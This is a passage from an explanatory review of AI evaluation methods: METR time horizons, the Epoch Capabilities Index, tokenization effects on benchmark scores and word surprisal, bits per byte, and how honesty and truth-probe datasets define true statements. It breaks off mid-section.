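Multiple-choice questions raise a different difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve greatly in a model that has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose there are four options and each is correct equally often. A model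 that always puts 100% on the first option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 1² + 1² = 2 the rest of the time, or 1.5 on average. A model that always gives every option 25% scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score has halved, but both models would be right a quarter of the time. So a model that slowly learns to hedge could produce a smooth curve before it can tell right options from wrong ones.

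Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had already plotted three text-generation tasks with all the metrics their benchmark provided, including several that give partial credit, and the sharp rise appeared in every plot. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compared models by training loss rather than size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even with continuous metrics.

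A sharp curve on an exact-match test is weak evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model, but it would be wrong to dismiss every such curve as an artefact. A sudden rise in exact match may also matter in its own right, because someone who needs a bank account number gets no benefit from one with most of the digits right.

### How long a task can an AI model complete?

Scores out of 100 stop being useful once models approach 100, so they are poor for following progress over many years. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals first attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's label is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The AI model then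 tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

Here a is higher for more capable models, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = a/b, and the model's 50% time horizon is

h = 2^(a/b)

The horizon refers to the time a person would need, and AI models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

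At an 80% success threshold, the left side of the formula is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter than at 50% by a factor of 2^(1.39/b). If b is the same for every model, all horizons shrink by the same factor and their doubling time stays the same. METR finds very similar trends at both thresholds, but comparisons between individual models are less stable. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 50% horizons of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 92 minutes for the earlier model o3, but 80% horizons of 25 and 20 minutes, so GPT-5's lead falls from 49% to 25%.

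The professionals METR timed have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task without the background knowledge of someone who does that work every day. METR therefore thinks its times are probably longer than such a person would need. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be unaffected, since log₂(2t) = log₂ t + 1.

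*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this kind of error on METR's data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose METR gave the longest tasks to its fastest people, so that an ordinary professional would need t^1.1 minutes for a task labelled t minutes. The logarithm of every horizon would then be 10% larger, and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR. The labels for long tasks are also the least certain. The task set METR adopted in January 2026 had 31 tasks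 that take eight hours or more, and only 5 of them had measured human times. The others had estimates.

**The tasks.** METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows what happened when METR replaced its original tasks with that larger set:

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
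| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

GPT-5's horizon is 16 times GPT-4's on the original tasks (about four doublings) and 59 times on the revised ones (almost six). METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, with a small contribution from new testing software. The new doubling time since 2023 is barely within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days.

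The estimated doubling time also depends on the period measured. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months for the years since 2019. On the revised tasks, the doubling time for the years since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months. Because both the tasks and the period differ, these two figures alone don't show how much progress sped up. But METR's original tasks also gave a shorter doubling time for recent years than for the whole period, so the new tasks don't fully explain the speed-up.

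By 2026 these tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that were estimated to take humans much longer.

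The November update also included work that no program can mark, whereas METR had designed the tasks behind its earlier time horizons to be marked by a program. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

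*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR would expect a gap in level, since it says that horizons probably vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October. This is harder to reconcile with METR's trend, and it suggests that the doubling time also depends on the kind of work.

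METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-estimates the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

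Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of the models' underlying ability, rescaled to the same range, nearly match METR's plotted values. They conclude that METR's method may in effect measure ability rather than human time. They also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours.

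### An index with two fixed points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks without tying the result to human time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates three kinds of number from the benchmark scores: a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope s for each benchmark. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As with Land and Bikel's abilities, adding a constant to every C and D changes nothing, so the scores can't determine where zero is or how large a unit should be. Epoch first fixes both with a mathematical rule and then rescales so that two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, get 130 and 150:

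ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The anchors have no margin of error because their scores are fixed, so the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

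Changing the anchors does not affect whether progress appears to accelerate. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If Epoch had set the anchors at 0 and 100 instead, every gain would be five times as large, so the gains would be 50 and 100, and the second would still be double the first. But a claim of acceleration does assume that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down. If each point gained in the second year represented half as much progress as each point gained in the first, progress would have been steady.

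Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula makes this true in one sense, because on any given benchmark each 10-point gain adds the same amount, 10s, to the log-odds of the expected score, ln(p / (1 − p)). However, another curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently, and the benchmark scores would be grounds for choosing one curve over another only if it fitted them better.

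Equal gains on the index also need not be equal gains on another measure. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a model series that gained 10 points a year would go from a time horizon of 1 hour to 4 hours after one year and 16 hours after two. Its yearly gain in hours would grow from 3 to 12, even though its yearly gain in ECI points stayed the same.

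Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizons before testing for acceleration. On that scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and only a shorter doubling time counts as acceleration. The paper finds strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in the time horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit on these three is a jump when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, arrived, followed by growth two to three times as fast as before. A fourth index, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, shows no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

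The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that if benchmark results are really only ordinal, they can show that one model is better than another but not whether progress is speeding up. This is correct if ranks are all we have. However, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates closely track the logarithm of METR's horizons, even though their method allows the relation between difficulty and human time to be curved. This gives some reason to treat the spacing between models as meaningful over the range of METR's tasks, but the support is limited because both methods use the same results and a similar S-shaped curve.

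The same assumption underlies a prominent claim about AI companies' own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew partly on ECI scores for Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as progress since October 2025 at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of that evidence.

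Even if ECI points are equal, the estimate depends on which models are included in the trend and on the shape of the line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with several selections of models, such as public ones only. One version that fitted well had a single jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

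## How do tokenization conventions change accuracy and word probabilities?

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Tokenization therefore matters earlier than scoring rules and reference points, which matter after the model has answered. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text. As a result, common words become one token and rare words become several.

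Tokenizers also differ in how they handle spaces. Most, including those of the GPT models, attach a space to the front of the word that follows it, so "on a mat" becomes "on", " a" and " mat". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) contrasts these with tokenizers that mark the ends of words. Both kinds of token preserve the text exactly, but the choice between them can affect the results when researchers turn a model's token probabilities into probabilities of words or answers.

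### The probability of "mat"

Psycholinguists use language models to test the theory that people take longer to process words that are harder to predict. They measure this difficulty by a word's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the word given the text before it. Researchers have usually calculated p by multiplying the probabilities of the word's tokens.

Suppose that after "I was a", a model gives " mat" a probability of 0.3, and that after " mat" it gives "ron" a probability of 0.9. The usual method gives

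matron: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

mat: 0.30

These add up to 0.57. But both words begin with the token " mat", so together they cannot exceed 0.30. The figure for "mat" is too high because it includes the cases where the word goes on to become "matron". The chance that the word ends after " mat" is only 0.1, so the probability of "mat" is

0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

If "matron" always ends after "ron", the two words now add up to 0.30, as they should.

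The usual method counts the surprisal of a word ending as part of the next word's surprisal. Suppose that after "I was a mat", the token "ron" has a probability of 0.9 and " in" has a probability of 0.05. If "mat" is known to be a complete word, "ron" is ruled out and the probability of "in" rises to 0.5.

| | Usual probability | Usual surprisal | Corrected probability | Corrected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
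| mat | 0.30 | 1.74 bits | 0.03 | 5.06 bits |
| in | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| mat in | 0.015 | 6.06 bits | 0.015 | 6.06 bits |

The surprisal of the whole phrase stays the same, so the choice of method would hardly affect a study that uses only totals for long texts. In a study of individual words, "mat" would appear easy and "in" hard with one method, and the reverse with the other.

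Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, proved that the usual word probabilities can add up to more than one. Their proof uses an extreme case in which a model is certain of a token and also certain of its continuation. The short word and the long word then both get a probability of 1. Their correction, which Pimentel and Meister derived independently, is

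P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(space after this word) / P(space after the previous word)

The division removes the cost of the space in front of the word, which now counts towards the previous word. (In the example, this probability was taken to be 1.)

The 0.30 is the correct probability that the next token is " mat". Calling it the probability of the word "mat" is an arithmetic error rather than a choice of convention. Researchers disagree about the separate question of whether the probability of a space should count towards the word before it or the word after it.

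### Does the correction change findings about reading?

Oh and Schuler first tested the correction on garden-path sentences, which mislead readers about their structure. In "When the guests left the room turned quiet", most people first read "the room" as what the guests left, and have to reconsider at "turned". A comma after "left" prevents this. Earlier studies had found that surprisal from language models greatly underestimates how much such sentences slow readers down.

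With surprisal from GPT-2 models, the correction lowered the predicted slowdown at the two words after the misleading point, and the reduction was significant in all but one comparison. After "the room", the models give a comma a high probability, so a plain space is surprising. The usual method adds this surprisal to "turned", where it looks like part of the garden-path effect, while the correction adds it to "room". The earlier conclusion therefore still holds, and the gap between the slowdown models predict and the slowdown people show is larger than researchers had thought.

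Oh and Schuler also measured how well surprisal from the Pythia models predicts reading times for ordinary texts. The correction made the fit worse on both datasets, especially for models early in training. Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on the same two datasets and two others. Few of the improvements were significant for individual models, but they were consistent across models.

Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two teams controlled differently for variables such as word length and frequency. If so, whether the correction improves or worsens the fit depends on how the analysis handles those variables. Fit to reading times is also a poor test of whether a probability is correct, since a miscalculated probability can happen to fit better. Using the correction, both teams confirmed an earlier finding that surprisal from larger models predicts reading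 times less well.

Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024), in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, argue that the analysis should not depend on tokens at all. People read characters, and researchers choose sentences for reading experiments without regard to any model's tokens. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same characters, using an approximation because there are so many. This gives a probability for any stretch of text, whether or not it matches a token. In one dataset, the surprisal of a word's first three characters was a better predictor of whether readers would skip the word than the surprisal of the whole word.

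Giulianelli and colleagues also dispute that the space after a word belongs to it. Oh and Schuler pointed out that in experiments that show one word at a time, a reader who sees "mat" knows it will not turn into "matron". Giulianelli and colleagues reply that the reader knows just as well that a space came before the word. Eye-tracking studies have traditionally counted the preceding space as part of the word, but several newer datasets split the gap on the screen evenly between the words on either side. A space character can't be split, so for these datasets Giulianelli and colleagues treat which word it belongs to as an empirical question.

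Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, tested both placements of the space on eye-movement data from 46 people. Surprisal significantly improved predictions of the duration of the first look at a word when the space belonged to the word before it, but not when it belonged to the word after it. Surprisal improved predictions of the total time spent on a word with both placements. The placement also affected the ground truth, because Kiegeland and colleagues counted a look at a space as a look at the word it belonged to.

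*surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that switching to characters and correcting for word boundaries both still depend on an assumption about which units readers predict, while researchers treat the theory itself as unchanged.

### One space before the answer letter

A space can also change a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. The prompt often lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher counts whichever of A, B, C or D has the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. For option D, the researcher looks up the token "D" if the prompt has a space after the colon, or " D", a different token, if it ends with the colon.

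Research groups and even standard testing software differ on whether to score the answer as "D" or as " D", with a leading space. Scoring "D" matches the list of options, which normally contains the letter without a space. But a tokenizer that processes "Answer: D" as a whole produces " D", so scoring " D" is closer to the text the model learned from.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models and MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions from 57 fields. All 15 models scored higher when the space and the letter formed one token, 13 of them significantly so. Four of the results were:

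| Model | Space apart from letter | Space together with letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | **82.31%** | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | **83.24%** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.17% | 60.28% |

Switching methods moved first place among the 15 models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama led by 0.38 points with one method and Qwen by 0.64 points with the other. Both leads are small, since a score near 82% on this many questions has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The change was larger in the lower half of the table, where Llama 3.1 8B led Mistral 7B by 1.3 points with one method and 3.65 points with the other.

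The effect varied between tests, and Qwen 2.5 72B gained 11.7 points on one benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the space affected the score more than the order of the options did, which changed it by about one point at most.

The effect shrinks when the model reasons step by step before answering. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 69.64% when the space before the answer letter was a separate token and 70.11% when it was joined to the letter, which is not a significant difference. The written reasoning usually makes the answer clear enough that the form of the last token matters little. Showing the model five solved examples helped less and left a gap of 1.9 points. Numbering the options 1 to 4 removed the effect, because the tokenizer separates a space from a following digit anyway.

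*Mind the Gap* recommends that everyone tokenize the space together with the answer letter. This is a sensible common standard, since no model did worse on MMLU that way, but the higher score isn't clearly the true one. Both methods use the same questions and answer key, and each score correctly measures the model's accuracy under one way of reading off its answer.

Models can often cope with unfamiliar tokenization. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the text of 20 benchmarks into random smaller tokens that the tokenizer would never have produced. Three models trained to follow instructions kept between 73% and 93% of their usual performance on average, and the strongest model lost the least. Models without that training wrote garbled replies when given text split into single characters.

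### Grouping digits from the left or the right

For arithmetic, changing the tokens can help. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every number of up to three digits and cuts longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left. People who write commas in a number group its digits from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give this addition as an example:

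| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

In the right-hand column, the last group always contains the hundreds, tens and units, so the model can add the numbers group by group. In the left-hand column, the sum has one more digit than the numbers above it, so its groups don't cover the same place values as theirs.

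Singh and Strouse gave the models 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight solved examples. Putting commas in the numbers, which forces the tokenizer to group from the right, raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8% and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. (These were the versions from March 2023.)

In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings when the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the sum had more digits than either number, as in the table, its accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25%. It almost always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries had no clear effect, though more carries make addition harder for people.

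Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas when they grouped the digits from the right, but separators that grouped them from the left did not help. This suggests that commas did not help simply because they are familiar or because they give the model more tokens to compute with. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well on numbers without commas if it first rewrote the problem with commas. A researcher who had tested only the plain format would therefore have underestimated how well the model could add.

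OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse could not regroup the digits without adding characters. Zheng and colleagues later changed the tokens without changing the text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 36.5% of additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers right with digits grouped from the left, as normal, and 70.2% with digits grouped from the right, without retraining.

The advantage isn't universal. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some newer models did as well or better with commas, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse when numbers contained any such formatting. Developers also use different conventions. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits. Trinity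 Large groups digits in threes from the right, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse's result.

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that models that tokenize numbers differently have learned different tasks. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step. A model with single-digit tokens can produce one digit at a time, using the digits it has already written.

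They trained small models on three-digit addition and separately varied how they tokenized the question and the answer. Only the models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, regardless of how the question was tokenized. The form of the question may still matter. Among models that wrote the whole answer as one token, the best versions averaged 98.9% accuracy if they read single digits and 85.3% if they read whole numbers.

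The number of tokens in the answer also affected what probes could find. Baeumel and colleagues wrote all numbers backwards, so that no digit depended on a later one, and trained linear probes on the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. In models that answered in one token, the probes could read all three digits of the sum by the last layer. In models that answered digit by digit, they could read the first digit, but accuracy on the others stayed near chance. These models work out the remaining digits later, so the probe results don't show that they are worse at addition. Probe position also matters in other research, such as when researchers choose which tokens a deception probe averages over.

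Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the models they tested split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without pointing out the difference. Some of the gaps between models in those comparisons may reflect tokenization rather than reasoning ability, but the survey can't show how many.

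### Bits per byte

Tokenizers also complicate the most basic measure of a language model, which is how well it predicts text. The standard score is the average surprisal per token, also called the loss. It is not comparable between tokenizers because they cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Bits per byte divides the total by the length of the text instead:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × average bits per token

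A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an English letter takes up one. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Bits per token | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | **3.2** | 800 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 200 | 3.8 | 760 | **0.76** |

Model A looks better per token only because its tokens are shorter and so easier to predict. Model B gives the whole text a higher probability. Measuring the probability of the whole text allowed *Byte Language Models* (2026) to compare models that read single bytes with models that read ordinary tokens.

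Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this is true in one sense and false in another. If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score however they cut it up. But models that have learned nothing do not get the same score. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, so every token costs log₂ V bits. With 256 single-byte tokens, that is 8 bits per byte. With 24,000 tokens that average four bytes each, it is

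log₂ 24,000 / 4 = 14.6 / 4 = 3.6 bits per byte

The second model starts with an advantage because its tokenizer already groups common sequences of letters. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

They also prove that no score can have all three of these properties: with a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best score; equal predictions get equal scores; and untrained models tie. A score with the first two properties must distinguish models whose predictions differ, and untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third, which is reasonable if the question is how well a model and its tokenizer together predict a text. To find out how much a model learned in training, a researcher could subtract the score of the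 untrained model.

A rival measure divides each token's probability by how common the token is. Across 56 published results, it correlated at 0.989 with bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the correlation was high because larger models do better on both measures. After they removed the differences between model sizes, it was 0.057, and different vocabulary sizes scored better on each measure.

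Lower bits per byte also does not guarantee better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined versions of one network that another researcher had trained with 85 different tokenizers on the same documents. On four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and score ranged from −0.30 to +0.02. A negative correlation is expected, because lower bits per byte should go with higher scores. The benchmark scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. But bits per byte also depends on how well the model predicts the exact wording and format of an answer, which a benchmark usually ignores.

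*Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that bits per byte is less suitable for comparing languages because some scripts use more bytes than others for the same content. In the usual encoding, a Russian letter takes two bytes. If a sentence takes 50 bytes in English and its translation takes 100 in Russian, a model that encodes each in 60 bits scores 1.2 bits per byte in English and 0.6 in Russian. It would seem to predict Russian twice as well, although the totals are equal.

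## How do honesty datasets decide what is true and what is deceptive?

Honesty datasets contain two kinds of label. One records whether a statement is true, which annotators can often look up. The other classifies a model's behaviour, such as whether it lied. Nobody can look this up, because it depends on what the model believes and perhaps on what it intends. Researchers use both kinds to train probes and to score models, so their conclusions depend on how they define "true" and "deceptive".

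### What counts as true?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama-2 models that separates true statements from false ones. By truth they mean only whether a factual statement is correct. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false, while "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value because it is a question with an answer. They also set aside insincere opinions, such as "I like that plan" from someone who hates it, and whether a reply follows instructions. "Paris is in Egypt" is false even if someone asked for a wrong answer.

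*The Geometry of Truth* uses simple statements in its main datasets to avoid disputes. The cities in these datasets all have more than 500,000 inhabitants, share their names with no other city on the list and lie in widely recognised countries. One of the researchers, a Spanish speaker, removed Spanish words that had several good translations.

A few labels still depend on convention. One of the paper's example statements, labelled "true", is that Sevastopol is in Ukraine. Russia has controlled the city since 2014 and claims it, while most countries regard it as Ukrainian, so the label depends on whether "in" refers to control or to legal status. A test set adapted from other researchers labels "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which fits the botanical definition of a vegetable better than the culinary one. The paper kept only the statements in that set on which the annotators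 agreed, but this doesn't remove conventions that all the annotators share.

Simple statements also make it hard to distinguish truth from properties that correlate with it. If the true statements in a dataset are also the widely believed ones, the labels for "true" and "widely believed" are identical, and a probe trained on them could have learned either. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this, but they did rule out the possibility that their probes merely detect likely text. Among negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the false ones tend to be more likely, and probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets.

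### Which end of the direction is "true"?

Marks and Tegmark trained most of their probes on truth labels, but they also used contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs none. It works with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The probe gives the two statements probabilities p and q of being true, and training makes this sum as small as possible:

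(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 50% for both.

The loss is zero for a perfect probe, which gives 1 to the true statement and 0 to the false one, and also for a probe that swaps these values in every pair. Reversing the sign of all the probe's weights turns one probe into the other, so the method can find the direction but not which end of it means "true".

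A researcher needs a few labelled statements to decide which end of a probe's scale means "true" and which means "false". Swapping the two would change a probe's accuracy from 95% to 5%, even though it still separates the statements in the same way.

In principle, logic could show which end of the direction means "true" without any facts. Pairs of statements with and without "not" can't help, because the rule for "not" still holds if true and false are swapped, but the rule for "and" fails. If two unrelated statements are each true half the time, joining them with "and" gives a true statement only a quarter of the time. If the ends were swapped, three quarters of these joined statements would seem to be true. This test works only if the direction really represents truth, including the truth of sentences containing "and".

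### What negated sentences change

Suppose a model represents both whether a statement about a city and a country is true and whether the city and country belong together.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |

The columns are the same in the first two rows, so a dataset with no negated sentences can't distinguish truth from association, even if every label is correct.

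Suppose further that the activations are tu + av, where t and a are the two numbers in the table and u and v are directions at right angles. One of the probes that Marks and Tegmark used, the mass-mean probe, takes the average activations of the true statements minus those of the false ones. Its direction is

2(u + v) for the affirmative sentences

2(u − v) for the negated sentences

2u for both together

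Only with both kinds of sentence does the association cancel out. A probe trained on the affirmative sentences may still work on the negated ones, depending on the sign of

(u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

If truth is the stronger signal, the probe transfers. If association is stronger, it gets the negated sentences backwards.

Marks and Tegmark found that Llama-2-13B separates true statements from false ones differently across its layers. In early layers, the direction from false to true for affirmative statements was opposite to the direction for negated ones. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. The researchers suggest that the model first computes something like how closely the terms in a statement are associated, and then a more abstract property.

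In "The Geometry of Truth", adding negated sentences about cities to the training data made probes more accurate on other datasets, mostly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish translations. Adding statements of the form "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" also helped. The effect on the model's behaviour was less consistent. The paper measured this by pushing the activations of false statements about translations along each probe's direction and recording how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE", where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for real true statements. For mass-mean probes in Llama-2-13B, adding the negated cities raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" reduced it from 0.71 to 0.26. So training data that made a probe more accurate did not always give a direction with more effect on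 the model's answers.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained on two labels, true and false, has to place every statement on a scale between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that some statements are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. They add "neither" as a third label and define all three by what a model knows. A statement is true if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and "neither" if it doesn't support either one strongly enough.

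By this definition, the correct label can differ from the factual one. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would count as neither true nor false for a model that had never encountered Bissau. Since researchers rarely know what was in a model's training data, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented names to represent things the model can't have learned.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to label such statements. Bertrand Russell held that "The present King of France is bald" is false because there is no such king. P. F. Strawson replied that it is neither true nor false, because the question of the king's hair doesn't arise. On Russell's analysis, "Staakess is in Marbate" is false and its denial can be true. The new datasets label both the statement and its negation "neither". This agrees with Strawson, but the reason for the label is that the model lacks information.

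Adding a third label, "neither", for invented statements revealed a weakness in probes trained only on true and false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and definitions of words. They let the older probes answer "neither" when uncertain, but these probes still often called invented statements true or false with high confidence. A new probe, sAwMIL, which learned all three classes, did better and transferred better to other topics.

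They also conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. Their probe has one direction for "is true" and another for "is false", and the cosine similarity between the two was above −1, the value for exact opposites. But the third label can produce this result by itself. Suppose each statement has two coordinates, one for truth (1, −1, or 0 for neither) and one for familiarity (1 for real things, 0 for invented ones). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on the first coordinate. If each direction is the average of its own class minus the average of the other two, the result is

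is true: (1, 1) − (−0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5)

is false: (−1, 1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−1.5, 0.5)

and the cosine similarity is (−2.25 + 0.25) / 2.5 = −0.8. Without the third class, it would be −1. Both directions now also have to exclude the invented statements, so they lean the same way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fit their probes differently, so the −0.8 isn't comparable with their figures, but a value above −1 doesn't rule out a single axis for truth.

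The steering tests support the new "is true" direction more clearly. Steering along it had a standardised effect of 0.44 on how likely the model was to answer correctly, compared with 0.16 for the mass-mean direction. However, an earlier probe trained only on true and false statements reached 0.41, so a causally relevant direction doesn't require a third label.

### What happens if invented cities count as true?

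In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a truth probe depends on the labels given to invented and fictional statements. They trained the sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, including false statements, invented ones ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and familiar fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). Then they relabelled either the invented statements or the fiction as "true", retrained the probe on the same activations, and tested it on factually true statements held out from training.

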